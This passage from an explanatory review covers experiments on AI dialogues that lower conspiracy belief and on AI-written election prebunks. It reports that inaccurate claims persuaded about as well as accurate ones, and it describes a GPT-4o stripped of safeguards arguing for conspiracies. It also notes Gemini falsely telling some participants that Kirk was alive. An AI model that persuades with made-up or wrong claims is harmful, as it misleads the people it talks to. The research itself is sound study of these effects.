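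The data still rule out very large losses of effect for most versions. Costello and colleagues estimate at least a 97% probability that each of the six variants that included evidence kept half or more of the standard effect. The result for the announced aim is the least certain, since its interval includes a loss of slightly more than half. On average, the six lowered belief by 0.6 points more than the standard dialogue, with an interval from 2.1 points less to 3.3 more. It would therefore be surprising if most of the removed features mattered much, though one of them still could.

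Removing parts of the dialogue one at a time can also miss parts that substitute for each other. Suppose people will listen to counterevidence if the AI seems either neutral or friendly. Removing just one of these qualities would make no difference, because the other would be enough. Only an experiment that removed both would show that people need one or the other. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test combinations.

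The experiments also didn't test a generic rebuttal. Every version with evidence responded to the participant's own theory and reasons, so the results can't show how much the tailoring adds.

### One message or a conversation

The single message in the second experiment lowered belief by 10.3 points more than the control conversation, even though people had no chance to object or ask questions. This was 79% of the full dialogue's effect, as mentioned earlier, with an interval of 58% to 101%. The dialogue was probably better, but perhaps only slightly.

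The dialogue's advantage may come from the amount of evidence it presented rather than from the exchange itself. The full dialogues contained 44 factual claims on average, compared with 19 in the single messages. A fair test of conversation would give the single-message group the same amount of material in one long message.

Conversation seems to matter more in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI persuasion on political issues with 76,977 British adults. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and with GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. The difference from the 79% is smaller than it looks, because the percentages have different bases. GPT-4o's message had 1/1.41, or 71%, of the conversation's effect, and for GPT-4.5 the figure is 66%. Both are well inside the interval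 from *Just the Facts*.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between single messages and conversations. But it compared only eight cases of single messages with four of conversations, which is too few to settle the question.

Early messages may produce most of the belief change in a conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), people rated their belief after every message from GPT-5 instead of only at the start and end. About half of the 84 people in this analysis barely changed their belief. The others changed theirs a lot early on, then went part of the way back. The topics were ordinary debating questions, such as whether social media makes people stupid, and the method sorts people into groups even when the real differences are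 gradual. Still, the pattern would help explain why one good message gets most of the effect.

Far fewer participants dropped out after starting in the single-message group (0.8%) than in the dialogue group. Eight of the 26 people who left the experiment had received no reply from the AI after a connection failed. Without those eight, the dialogue group still lost 3.7% of its participants, compared with about 1% in each of the other groups. If everyone who left is counted as unchanged, the message's effect relative to the dialogue's rises only slightly, from 79% to 82%.

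### What the AI wrote

In the experiments, removing evidence and reasoning weakened the effect, but "evidence" could mean many things. Costello and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rate the AI's first message in each conversation on 16 strategies, which they grouped into five families.

Belief fell further when the AI relied more on rebutting the person's claims, offering other explanations and pointing out flaws in logic. An increase of one standard deviation in the use of these tactics was associated with an extra fall of 4.9 points. The same increase in citing sources and experts was associated with an extra fall of 3.2 points. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy had no clear relationship with belief change.

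These are correlations, because nobody randomly assigned the AI's strategy within each version. Some theories are easier to refute, which would give the AI more evidence to use and the believer more reason to change their mind. Belief fell by about 21 points for the moon landing and 18 for September 11, but did not fall among the 17 people who talked about MK Ultra, which was a real CIA programme. These comparisons had no control group. The second experiment had one and found no reliable difference in the effect between topics, but its groups for each topic were very small.

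The researchers also extracted about 58,000 factual claims from the AI's messages and sorted them by type. The number of specific, checkable facts in a conversation did not predict how much belief fell. But belief fell further when a larger share of the claims were inferences about what would follow if the theory were true, for example, that thousands of people would have had to keep a faked moon landing secret for over 50 years. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, belief fell by an extra 1.5 points. When the share of moral and political claims was 10 percentage points higher, belief fell by 2 points less.

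So the paper's title is a little misleading. A model that only lists facts might do worse than one that explains why those facts make the theory unlikely. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) supports this, finding that AI dialogues reduced belief in theories about events so recent that there was little evidence to cite against them. It suggests that appeals to critical thinking and humility may have been enough, because there is also little evidence for such new theories.

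In political persuasion, the number of claims seems to matter a great deal. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models one of eight persuasion strategies. The most effective, an instruction to provide facts and evidence, was 27% more persuasive than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Across strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The two findings are less contradictory than they look, because Hackenburg's team compared the averages of different strategies, while Costello's compared individual conversations on the same topic. The studies also dealt with different kinds of belief. A voter with no firm view on a policy may be moved by each new consideration, while a conspiracy believer may be relying on two or three pieces of evidence, so more facts about something else won't help.

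More worryingly, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. People who had read more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

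*Just the Facts* shows that people respond to what they take for evidence, but not that they can tell good evidence from bad, because it had no version with false evidence. In the 2024 experiments, nearly all the claims that the fact-checker examined were true, but that depended on the model. A model that made up its evidence might have persuaded people just as well.

Participants' explanations fit the view that evidence changed their minds. Most people whose belief had fallen mentioned the AI's facts and logic, and far fewer mentioned its expertise or trustworthiness. People who had not changed their minds often complained about missing sources or a lack of depth. These answers are weak evidence, because people don't always know why they changed their minds, and it is more flattering to say they were persuaded by facts than by the AI's niceness.

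### Who changes their mind

The dialogues lowered belief even among people with little trust in AI, which suggests that people weren't simply deferring to the machine. Costello and colleagues pooled their second experiment with both experiments from 2024, for a total of 2,594 people. People with low trust in AI (one standard deviation below the mean) lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than similar people in the control groups, compared with 17.4 points for people with high trust. Each extra step on the seven-point trust scale went with a 2.1-point larger effect.

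Trust therefore helps, but most of the effect doesn't seem to depend on it. The evidence that trust helps relies on the pooled data, because the relationship was not detectable in the second experiment alone. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* also found that the dialogues worked when people thought they were talking to a human.

The smaller effect on important beliefs, described earlier, was statistically significant in the larger 2024 experiment but not in the experiment with GPT-5.2.

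The dialogue also weakened beliefs that friends and family share, which might be hard to give up. Among the quarter of participants who reported the most agreement from people close to them, it lowered belief by 7.3 points more than the control conversation did. The single message lowered belief by only 3.9 points more than the control among similar participants, and it also had a clearly smaller effect on important beliefs. Conversation may therefore have a larger advantage with committed believers than the overall figure of 79% suggests, but the experiment was too small to establish that the two formats differ in this way.

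People who had already heard many counterarguments responded about as much as people who had heard few. People who considered the earlier counterarguments weak responded less (about 9 points, compared with 16 for people who thought better of them). They may dismiss evidence in general, or their theory may be closer to the truth, so the counterarguments really are weak.

The evidence account also predicts a larger effect on people who think beliefs should change with the evidence. In the first 2024 experiment, the effect was about 12 points for people who scored low on this kind of open-minded thinking and about 20 for people who scored high. But participants answered the open-mindedness questions about 12 days after the conversation, and those who had changed their minds may have described themselves as more open-minded as a result. Average scores were nearly the same in the treatment and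 control groups, which makes this explanation less likely.

Costello and colleagues did not plan these subgroup comparisons, or the analyses of what the AI wrote, before they collected the data. Unplanned comparisons can turn up differences that don't replicate. In the second experiment, the dialogue's effect was 17 points for women and 9 for men, a significant difference even after correcting for the number of comparisons, but it did not appear in the first experiment or in either of the 2024 experiments. The result for trust is more credible because it was in the same direction in all three experiments that could test it.

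### Evidence and motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning means handling evidence so as to protect a conclusion one wants to reach, for example by ignoring the facts against it. Costello and colleagues (2024) connect it to the view that conspiracy theories meet emotional needs. Believers may also want to protect their ties to a group, which could be another reason facts alone don't change their minds.

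The results are hard to reconcile with that view. Evidence lowered belief even when the AI offered little warmth. The AI that used no facts addressed feelings more but lowered belief much less, although a few sentences of sympathy from a chatbot are not a serious attempt to meet anyone's need for control or belonging. In the second experiment, 23% of people who had leaned toward believing their theory leaned against it after the dialogue, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

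The results are consistent with a weaker version of motivated reasoning. Most participants still leaned toward their theory afterwards, and the average rating was 66. The effects were also smaller for important beliefs, as one would expect if people defend some beliefs harder than others.

Motivation could also affect beliefs earlier, when people choose what to read and whom to talk to. The experiment bypasses that choice by paying people to read a detailed reply to their own arguments. Someone might respond reasonably to such a reply and still spend years avoiding anything like it. In that case, conspiracy theories would last mainly because believers rarely see good counterevidence, which is close to what Costello and colleagues conclude. An assistant could supply that evidence, but only to people willing to ask.

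### Whether a person could do as well

If people change their minds mainly because of the evidence, it shouldn't matter much who provides it. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might be about as effective if they could supply comparable evidence. This is a prediction, since their experiments had no human debunkers.

The closest test comes from political persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues and research them in advance. The AI was still 4.6 points more persuasive than they were. Coaching the debaters with the same AI narrowed the gap but did not close it.

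The researchers then made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. With these limits, the AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

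This supports the idea that a person with the same evidence would do as well, but also shows how hard that is in a live conversation. The debaters also knew the topics weeks ahead. Most debunkers lack that advantage and may not know which theory a conspiracy believer will bring up.

The slowed-down AI's results can be reconciled with those of the short-reply version in *Just the Facts*, which worked as well as the standard dialogue. The short replies still averaged almost 200 words, nearly four times as long as the slowed-down AI's, and the number of claims fell only from about 26 to 18. Halving a long reply may remove mostly padding and leave most of the arguments that a cut to 55 words removes.

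The single-message result suggests a way around the speed problem. Someone could ask a friend why they believe a theory, spend an evening researching those reasons and write one careful reply. The friend may also trust them more than they would trust a stranger or a chatbot. Neither team tested this, and it would test the prediction better than another live debate.

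## Prebunking written by AI

The dialogues in the last two sections started from a belief that a person already held and could explain. Prebunking happens before there is an argument to answer, so the AI has to predict which false claim people will encounter and describe it clearly enough that they recognise it later, without making it convincing.

### Inoculation theory

Prebunking goes back to the American psychologist William McGuire, who in the early 1960s studied beliefs that hardly anyone disputes, such as that people should brush their teeth after meals. People never have to defend these beliefs, so McGuire expected the beliefs to give way under a first attack, much as a body without immunity gives way to a new virus. He compared giving people extra arguments for a belief with showing them a few arguments against it and rebutting those. The rebuttals protected the belief better when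 people later read a full attack, and they helped even when the attack used different arguments.

A modern inoculation message usually warns people that someone may try to mislead them, presents a weakened version of the false argument, and rebuts it. In theory, the warning motivates people to prepare by making them feel that their belief is under threat, and the rebuttal gives them arguments they can use to defend it.

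The evidence that prebunking works by making people feel threatened is mixed. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory*, players got better at recognising misinformation. Learning how persuasion works helped to explain the improvement, but feeling threatened did not. If that result holds more widely, an assistant could leave out the alarming part of the warning without making prebunking much less effective.

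Technique-based prebunking can apply to more claims than a message about a single rumour. For instance, a false dilemma presents two options as if there were no others ("either we close the border or the country collapses"), and someone who learns to spot the technique can recognise it in topics that nobody predicted. But people can also use false dilemmas to argue for true claims, so recognising the technique doesn't establish whether the claim is true.

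### Games, videos and boosters

Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden of the University of Cambridge built technique training into Bad News, an online game in which players gain followers by spreading fake news. Players learn six common techniques, such as impersonating experts and stirring up emotions. The first evaluation compared players' ratings before and after the game but had no control group. *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) added one. Its 196 participants rated 18 fake headlines, played either Bad News or an unrelated game, and rated the headlines again. The Bad News players improved more at spotting the techniques and became more confident in their judgments.

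Videos demand less of people than a game does. In 2022, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues tested short videos about manipulation techniques such as false dilemmas and scapegoating, first in controlled experiments and then as YouTube advertisements. In the YouTube test of about 22,600 people, those who had seen a video were about 5% better at naming the technique in a sample headline within a day of watching. The gain was small, but these people were on YouTube for other reasons. Later tests of election videos in several countries also found small effects (Cohen's d between about 0.08 and 0.38), and 50-second videos worked more consistently than 20-second ones.

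The protection fades, so researchers have tried "booster shots" (reminders or repeat sessions). *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) reports that the effects of Bad News were still detectable after 13 weeks when players had regular boosters. The effects of a longer intervention don't necessarily last longer. In the COVID-19 study, a brief inoculation message still helped people seven days later, while the effect of a five-day game had disappeared by the follow-up.

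### Better judgment or more suspicion

All 18 headlines in the test by Basol and colleagues were fake, so it could not tell better discernment from general suspicion.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists borrowed from radar research, separates the two. Let *H* be the share of false headlines that a person calls false, and *F* the share of true headlines that they wrongly call false. Their ability to discriminate is:

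*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The numbers below are invented.

| | False headlines called false | True headlines called false | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 69% | 31% | 1.0 |
| After, if players are only more suspicious | 84% | 50% | 1.0 |
| After, if players discriminate better | 84% | 31% | 1.5 |

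The simple difference between the two percentages can mislead. For the suspicious players, it falls from 38 points to 34, as if their ability had declined, although *d′* has not changed.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's reanalysis, described earlier, used this calculation and concluded that the games mostly made players more suspicious. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, reached a similar result with new data. Four teams of psychology students each repeated the Basol experiment with more true posts. All four found that Bad News lowered belief in false posts and lowered belief in true posts by the same or nearly the same amount. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, tested the game with true and fake headlines from India and found no evidence that players became better at telling them apart.

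One reply from supporters of inoculation is that the games teach people to recognise manipulation, and that critics are judging them by a different outcome. Roozenbeek and colleagues explain that in most of the studies, the researchers wrote the misleading posts themselves and chose them because they used a technique from the game. Some of those posts contained some truth. This is a fair description of the experiments, but supporters who make this argument give up much of what people want from prebunking, which is fewer false beliefs.

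*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, describes five studies with 7,286 participants who learned to recognise emotional manipulation. They got better at recognising it, but they got better at telling true from false only when they also received an accuracy prompt, a reminder to consider whether the content was true. An assistant could add such a reminder in one sentence.

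The other reply is the meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues, discussed earlier, which suggests that inoculation improves discrimination on average. That average covers many games, videos and sets of headlines, so a particular game could still do nothing for particular headlines, as Seabrooke's team found. Van der Linden co-wrote the meta-analysis and helped to create Bad News, while Modirrousta-Galian and Higham co-wrote two of the critical papers. An experiment that both sides designed together would be more useful than another reanalysis.

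### How a model writes a prebunk

Experts traditionally write a new prebunking message for each rumour, but rumours spread faster than they can write. In *Prebunking Elections Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the messages for five rumours about American elections: widespread voter fraud, inaccurate voter rolls, hacked voting technology, faulty voting-machine software, and the "blue shift", in which vote totals move toward the Democrats after election day as officials count more ballots.

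The prompt began with a long explanation of the project and why it was safe, presumably because a model might otherwise refuse to write false claims about elections. The model then had to write the three classic parts of a prebunk. The weakened dose had to be two or three sentences, with emotional language and exaggerated claims but no specific names, places or exact numbers. The rebuttal had to explain the tactics and put any real discrepancies in proportion to the total vote. The model also received an article promoting the rumour, an example to imitate, and facts from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had a web page on election rumours.

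Most of the human work went into the prompt. The researchers generated an article about voter fraud, had experienced prebunk writers review it, then revised the prompt and regenerated the article until the reviewers were satisfied. They used the same prompt for the other four rumours. Linegar said in Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* that it took many attempts to get the model to weaken the claims without repeating them word for word.

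According to the published abstract, quoted in WashU's *Betsy Sinclair Publishes New Article on AI and Misinformation*, articles written with human feedback were no more effective than articles written by AI alone. The evidence for this is thin. Only the voter fraud article had human feedback, and it was compared with four AI-only articles about other rumours, so any effect of the feedback can't be separated from differences between the rumours. The AI-only articles lowered belief by an estimated 0.10 points more on a scale from 0 to 10, but the interval runs from 0.38 points more to 0.19 points less.

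An effective prebunking article can still contain errors. The voter fraud article describes a recount in Maricopa County, Arizona, in which Joe Biden gained 99 votes and Donald Trump lost 261. It gives these changes as 0.0017% of the county's votes, but with the 2.1 million ballots it reports, the correct figure is about 0.017%, ten times as high. The article also names the county, the company that ran the recount and its chief executive, although the prompt asked for general language in the weakened dose.

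The error doesn't affect the argument, since both percentages are tiny. But this was the one article that experts had reviewed until they were satisfied, and a reader who already suspects a cover-up could take a wrong number as evidence of one. Caltech says the system can produce articles for new rumours without further human review. Someone can check the arithmetic in five articles for an experiment, but a public tool that drafts prebunks on demand would need a person or a second program to check each one.

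### The election experiment

The polling company YouGov recruited 4,293 registered US voters in August 2024. Linegar and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of the five rumours, and then either the prebunk for that rumour or an AI-written article about remote work and city planning. Everyone then read an article promoting the rumour. The researchers had adapted this article from the right-wing news site Breitbart and shortened it to take two or three minutes to read. Participants rated their belief in the rumour from 0 to 10 before and after, and 3,520 of them (82%) rated it again in a second survey. The researchers call this a one-week follow-up, although based on the survey dates, the gap could have been anywhere from 7 to 19 days. People in the two groups were about equally likely to return.

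| Effect of the prebunk, 0 to 10 scale | Right after (95% interval) | Follow-up (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the assigned rumour | −0.55 (−0.68 to −0.42) | −0.17 (−0.31 to −0.03) |
| Confidence that ballots nationwide will be counted accurately | +0.19 (0.10 to 0.28) | +0.02 (−0.09 to 0.12) |

A week later, the effect on belief in the rumours was still measurable, at about 30% of its original size, but the effect on confidence in the election was not. Caltech's article incorrectly says that the effect on confidence lasted.

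Linegar and colleagues also report that the prebunk increased belief in true statements about elections, and that the increase lasted until the follow-up. This matters for the dispute about discernment, because people who had merely become suspicious would have doubted the true statements too. However, this is the least prominent of the results and is missing from the published abstract, which covers only rumours and confidence.

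Most of the immediate effect came from stopping a rise in belief. Average belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 after the Breitbart article among people without a prebunk, but went from 4.85 to 4.78 among people who had one. The voter rolls article was the most persuasive, raising belief by a full point without a prebunk and by only 0.05 with one. The blue shift article didn't raise belief on average, which is probably why the prebunk against it had no clear effect.

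Among people who came back for the follow-up and had not seen a prebunk, belief was 4.82 at the start and 4.87 at the end, so nearly all of the false article's effect on belief had worn off by itself. The gap between the groups would therefore have narrowed even if the prebunk had lost none of its strength. To test fairly whether the protection lasts, researchers would need to show people the false article a week after the prebunk instead of a few minutes after it.

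The share of people who were more confident than not in the national election fell by 4.5 percentage points without a prebunk and by 2.8 points with one, so the prebunk protected about 1.7 people in every hundred. The researchers describe this as inoculating "around a third of participants", but it is a third of the 4.5-point fall, not of the participants. In the published abstract, they write more carefully that prebunking "modestly offset" the decline.

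Prebunking affected belief in the rumours about equally across parties, and the researchers found no backlash. Republicans' average belief began at about 7.3 out of 10, so many of them had clearly heard the rumours before, and for them the article was closer to a debunking. Psychologists call this therapeutic inoculation. It is convenient for an assistant, which can't know what each user has already heard.

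Prebunking messages also work when AI doesn't write them, but AI makes them faster to produce. In *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) tested messages in the United States and Brazil that warned of false claims about future elections and explained how officials keep elections secure. The messages made elections more credible to people, as did corrections from trusted sources who had no political interest in making them.

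### A chatbot against a fixed article

At least one large trial has compared live prebunking conversations with fixed text. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,432 registered voters who took part in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. The researchers assigned about 90% of them to a chatbot and 10% to an article. Within each format, some people got prebunking about voter fraud or voter rolls and the rest got unrelated material about voting. Everyone then read two real articles promoting rumours on their assigned topic.

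The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and followed a script, unlike the chatbots in the conspiracy experiments, which argued freely. One copy of the model classified each user message, for example as a question, a disagreement or an attempt to hijack the bot. A second tracked the script and decided whether to move on. A third wrote the reply, using the text of the prebunking articles and facts from CISA. The chatbot first asked whether the person would like a refresher about claims of election fraud, then took them through two articles, and finally asked whether their thinking about the claims had changed.

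With both formats combined, prebunking lowered belief in the rumours by 0.32 points immediately and by 0.20 points at a follow-up about a week after the election. Confidence in the national election rose by 0.16 points at first, but the difference was no longer statistically significant at the follow-up. By then people knew that Trump had won, and Republicans' confidence in the count had jumped. That increase was several times the size of the prebunking effect and could easily have hidden it.

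The researchers had predicted that the chatbot would beat the article. For belief in the rumours, the estimates point the other way.

| Immediate effect, 0 to 10 scale | Article (95% interval) | Chatbot (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the assigned rumour | −0.61 (−0.92 to −0.30) | −0.27 (−0.38 to −0.16) |
| Confidence in the national election | 0.00 (−0.20 to 0.20) | +0.16 (0.09 to 0.23) |

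Linegar and colleagues conclude that the two formats perform comparably on rumours, which is cautious given that the article's estimated effect is more than twice the chatbot's. Only 624 people were in the article condition, though, and the difference is borderline significant. It shrinks when the analysis includes people who didn't finish the survey. But the article's effect is close to the 0.55 points from the August experiment, so it is less likely to be a fluke. There is no evidence here that a conversation helps people resist a specific rumour more than an article does. It may do more for broader confidence in elections, but that difference could also be chance.

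The chatbot probably did worse partly because many people hardly used it. They had to leave the survey for a separate website, and 31% of those assigned to the chatbot sent fewer than three messages. Excluding these people, and those who had barely glanced at their article, raised the combined effect on rumours from 0.32 to 0.46. But people chose whether to engage, and fewer did so with the prebunking chatbot (67%) than with the unrelated one (71%), so this comparison is no longer fully random. The 0.32 figure is also more realistic for a product, since its users can ignore it too.

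About a third of the 8,093 people the researchers randomised were missing from the final sample. The loss was similar in both groups, and the researchers calculated that allowing for the small imbalance would put the simple difference in rumour belief between 0.14 and 0.48 points, so dropout seems unlikely to have reversed the direction of the result.

These effects are far smaller than those of the debunking dialogues. On a 0 to 100 scale, 0.32 is about 3 belief points, compared with roughly 13 in the work by Costello and colleagues. Much of the gap comes from who took part. The conspiracy experiments admitted only people who already leaned toward a theory they had chosen themselves. The election experiments included everyone, and Democrats began with an average belief of about 2.5 out of 10, so their belief had less room to fall. There was also little increase in belief to prevent, since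 the false articles in this trial raised it by only 0.19 points without prebunking.

### Why prebunking is a harder job for an assistant

In both election experiments, the researchers knew which rumour people would read because they were going to show it to them. An ordinary assistant doesn't know which rumours its users will come across. Suppose it warns 1,000 users about a rumour and 100 of them later encounter it. If the warning lowers belief by half a point on a 10-point scale in those 100 and does nothing for the rest, the average benefit is 0.05 points, a tenth of what an experiment would report. The other 900 users have spent time on a false claim they might never have heard without the assistant.

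Debunking avoids this problem because the user raises the claim, and the assistant can respond to what that person believes and why. A prebunk has to be general, so it loses the tailoring that makes an AI more useful than a leaflet. The chatbot trial suggests this, because a scripted conversation about a rumour chosen in advance did no better than a page of text.

The user also hasn't asked for a prebunk. Someone who wants to know when the polls close may not welcome three paragraphs about false claims that votes were cast in dead people's names. The trial's participants had a reason to stay because they were in a survey, but nearly a third of those assigned to the chatbot still barely took part.

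Prebunking fits best when the assistant can predict the rumour from the user's question. If someone asks how officials count postal votes, the assistant can explain as part of its answer that the totals may shift after election night and that some people will call this fraud. Caltech reports that Linegar's team is working with state officials on chatbots that answer voters' questions using their state's laws and procedures. Such chatbots would have many chances to prebunk rumours this way.

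The assistant can also wait to give a warning until the user is looking at something misleading, such as an article they have pasted in for a summary. It then has less to predict, but a warning this late is close to debunking. *AI Watchdog* notes that most of the evidence for prebunking comes from static media, and that it is unclear whether the protection carries over to conversations that mix helpful and manipulative messages. It therefore treats the timing of a warning as something to test rather than assuming that earlier is better.

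## Whether the change spreads to other beliefs and behaviour

Most people hold several false beliefs, and few will sit through a long conversation with an AI about each. A conversation that corrects one false belief is therefore more useful if it also weakens others, reduces a prejudice tied to the belief, or changes what the person does. Effects on things the intervention did not address are called spillover. Whether the method works on new topics is a separate question, which matters most just after a shocking event, when rumours spread quickly and there are few facts to rebut them with.

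### Theories about events that have just happened

For old conspiracy theories, an LLM can draw on decades of investigations and rebuttals in its training data. For theories about a shooting in the past week, that material doesn't exist yet. If the dialogues work by supplying evidence, they should work badly on these new theories.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested this after a gunman wounded Donald Trump in July 2024 and again after another gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The surveys began three days after the first shooting and six days after the second. The analysis covers Americans whose written views a model classified as conspiratorial or possibly so, 472 in the first study and 1,042 in the second. Half were assigned to a conversation of at least five rounds with Google's Gemini, which argued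 against their theory. A quarter read a list of 15 sourced facts about the event, and the rest debated cats versus dogs with the AI.

Both shootings happened after Gemini's training data ended, so the researchers put the facts into its instructions. They separated confirmed facts from rumours that reporters had debunked and from open questions, such as the first gunman's motive. In the Kirk study, Gemini could also search the web, but in 34 conversations it still told people that Kirk had not been murdered, a serious mistake with someone who already suspects a cover-up. Excluding those conversations did not materially change the immediate results.

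The table shows how ratings after the dialogue differed from ratings in the other two groups, on a 0 to 100 scale. "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Compared with | Trump shooting | Kirk shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in own theory | Unrelated chat | −7.0 | −7.5 |
| Belief in own theory | Fact list | −5.6 | −6.5 |
| Belief in a cover-up | Unrelated chat | −7.0 | −7.5 |
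| Belief in a cover-up | Fact list | −3.2 (n.s.) | −5.9 |
| Trust in the official explanation | Unrelated chat | +2.4 (n.s.) | +5.1 |
| Trust in the official explanation | Fact list | −0.1 (n.s.) | +2.2 (n.s.) |

The method also worked on new theories, but the effect was roughly half as large as for established ones. The shortage of facts may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that the earlier experiments admitted only people who rated their theory at 50 or higher, while the experiments on new theories also included undecided people, whose belief had less room to fall.

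Subtracting one comparison from the other suggests the fact list lowered belief by only about a point more than talking about pets did. *Just the Facts* had no generic rebuttal to compare with its tailored ones, and this result partly fills that gap. But the list only stated facts, while Gemini argued from them and replied to objections, so we can't attribute the difference between them to tailoring alone.

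In the Trump study, 32 people left the dialogue group before finishing, compared with three from the unrelated chat and none from the fact list. The researchers counted everyone who left as unchanged. Under much harsher assumptions about those people, the dialogue's advantage over the fact list is still certain in the Kirk study but not in the Trump study.

### How the AI argued without much evidence

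The researchers split Gemini's messages into sentences and had GPT-4o label the strategies in each, to see what Gemini did when it had little to cite. GPT-4o's labels agreed with the majority of human coders on about 92% of a sample of 300 sentences. The researchers then labelled older dialogues about classic conspiracy theories the same way.

In the Trump conversations, the share of sentences using facts and logic was about 10 percentage points lower than in the classic ones. Gemini more often urged caution while so much was unknown (by 7 points), recommended credible sources (6 points) and asked questions meant to make people reflect (5 points). In one message, it distinguished a lack of complete transparency from a deliberate cover-up. In another, it asked what kind of evidence would support or challenge the person's suspicions. The Kirk conversations, where more was known about the killer,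 were much like the classic ones, except that Gemini talked more about the harm conspiracy theories do.

This doesn't establish that appeals to caution changed people's minds, because the researchers did not assign the strategy at random. The classic dialogues also used OpenAI's models, so some of the contrast may come from differences between companies' models. It may also be easier to change people's minds about new theories because believers have little evidence for them either.

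Success is also harder to define here. Nobody knew the first gunman's motive at the time, so it was reasonable to agree that there were "hidden or undisclosed factors" behind the shooting. Agreement with that statement was about 7.6 points lower after talking to Gemini than after the unrelated chat, which may show greater caution but not necessarily greater accuracy. Some events do involve a conspiracy, so an AI instructed to argue against every theory in the first week will sometimes argue against a true one before anyone can tell that it is true.

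### Other conspiracy theories

Learning from one case does not automatically carry over to the next. In BIT's trial, people who had followed an AI's advice about one sunk cost were just as biased about another a few minutes later. The effect may spread more easily between conspiracy theories, because an argument against one often applies to others. Someone who accepts that thousands of people could not have kept a faked moon landing secret also has a reason to doubt other large plots.

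In the first of their 2024 experiments, Costello and colleagues asked people about 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. Leaving out the theory that a person had discussed, average belief fell by 3.1 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.6 in the control group, a difference of about 4.7. (These figures predate the correction of the data.)

That average includes many theories that participants had never believed. For the theories they did believe at the start, belief fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 in the control group. The control group's fall is probably regression to the mean. The difference of about 6 points is a bit more than a third of the 16.8-point effect on the theory under discussion. Two months later the difference was still 5.3 points, with an interval from 2.3 to 8.4.

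If people believed 15 false conspiracy theories less, they could have become better at judging such claims, or just less willing to believe in conspiracies. The questionnaire also included three true conspiracies, such as the tobacco industry hiding the dangers of smoking, but the reported spillover covers only the false ones. If belief in the true ones fell as much, people would not have become better at telling true conspiracies from false ones.

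Spillover can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. Belief in other conspiracy theories also fell when the model argued against the theory, and rose when the model argued in favour. The analysis was exploratory and had no control group that discussed an unrelated topic, but it suggests that spillover doesn't depend on learning to reason well. People may instead update their general sense of how often powerful groups conspire, in whichever direction the AI argues.

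### The next event in the news

A stronger test is whether a conversation affects how people interpret later events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman was found hiding on his property. A follow-up survey of participants in the unfolding-events study began four days later, and 270 of the original believers replied.

People who had debated their theory with Gemini were less likely to think that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about the second incident (odds ratio 0.52, interval 0.31 to 0.84). They were also less likely to think that the truth would be hidden from most people (0.48, interval 0.29 to 0.78). Halving the odds of a belief reduces the share of people who hold it by less than half. For example, if 60% of the comparison group had held the second view (an invented figure), their odds would have been 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 0.48 gives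 odds of 0.72, or a share of 42%.

The follow-up to the Kirk study was preregistered and about three times larger. In late September 2025, an attacker shot worshippers and set fire to a Latter-day Saint church in Michigan. Among the 872 believers who answered questions about the attack in October, those who had debated Kirk's death were not clearly less suspicious than the rest (a difference of −0.46 points, with an interval from −3.30 to 2.37).

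The researchers note that fewer people held conspiracy beliefs about the church attack to begin with, which left less to prevent. The similarity between events may also matter. The second Trump incident involved the same target and the same Secret Service, so people could reuse specific things they had learned from Gemini, while the church attack had little in common with Kirk's death except violence. The null result doesn't rule out spillover, however. If spillover were the same fraction of the main effect as in 2024, it would be about 2 points here, well inside the interval.

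The October survey also asked about broader ideas, such as whether small secret groups control world politics. The dialogue group scored 3.3 points lower than the others, a barely significant difference (interval 0.09 to 6.57). Dropout exaggerated this difference, because people who returned from the dialogue group were somewhat less inclined to believe in a cover-up than those who dropped out, while the reverse was true in the comparison groups. When the researchers gave more weight to returning participants who resembled the missing ones, the estimate shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant.

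### A regression that follows the change

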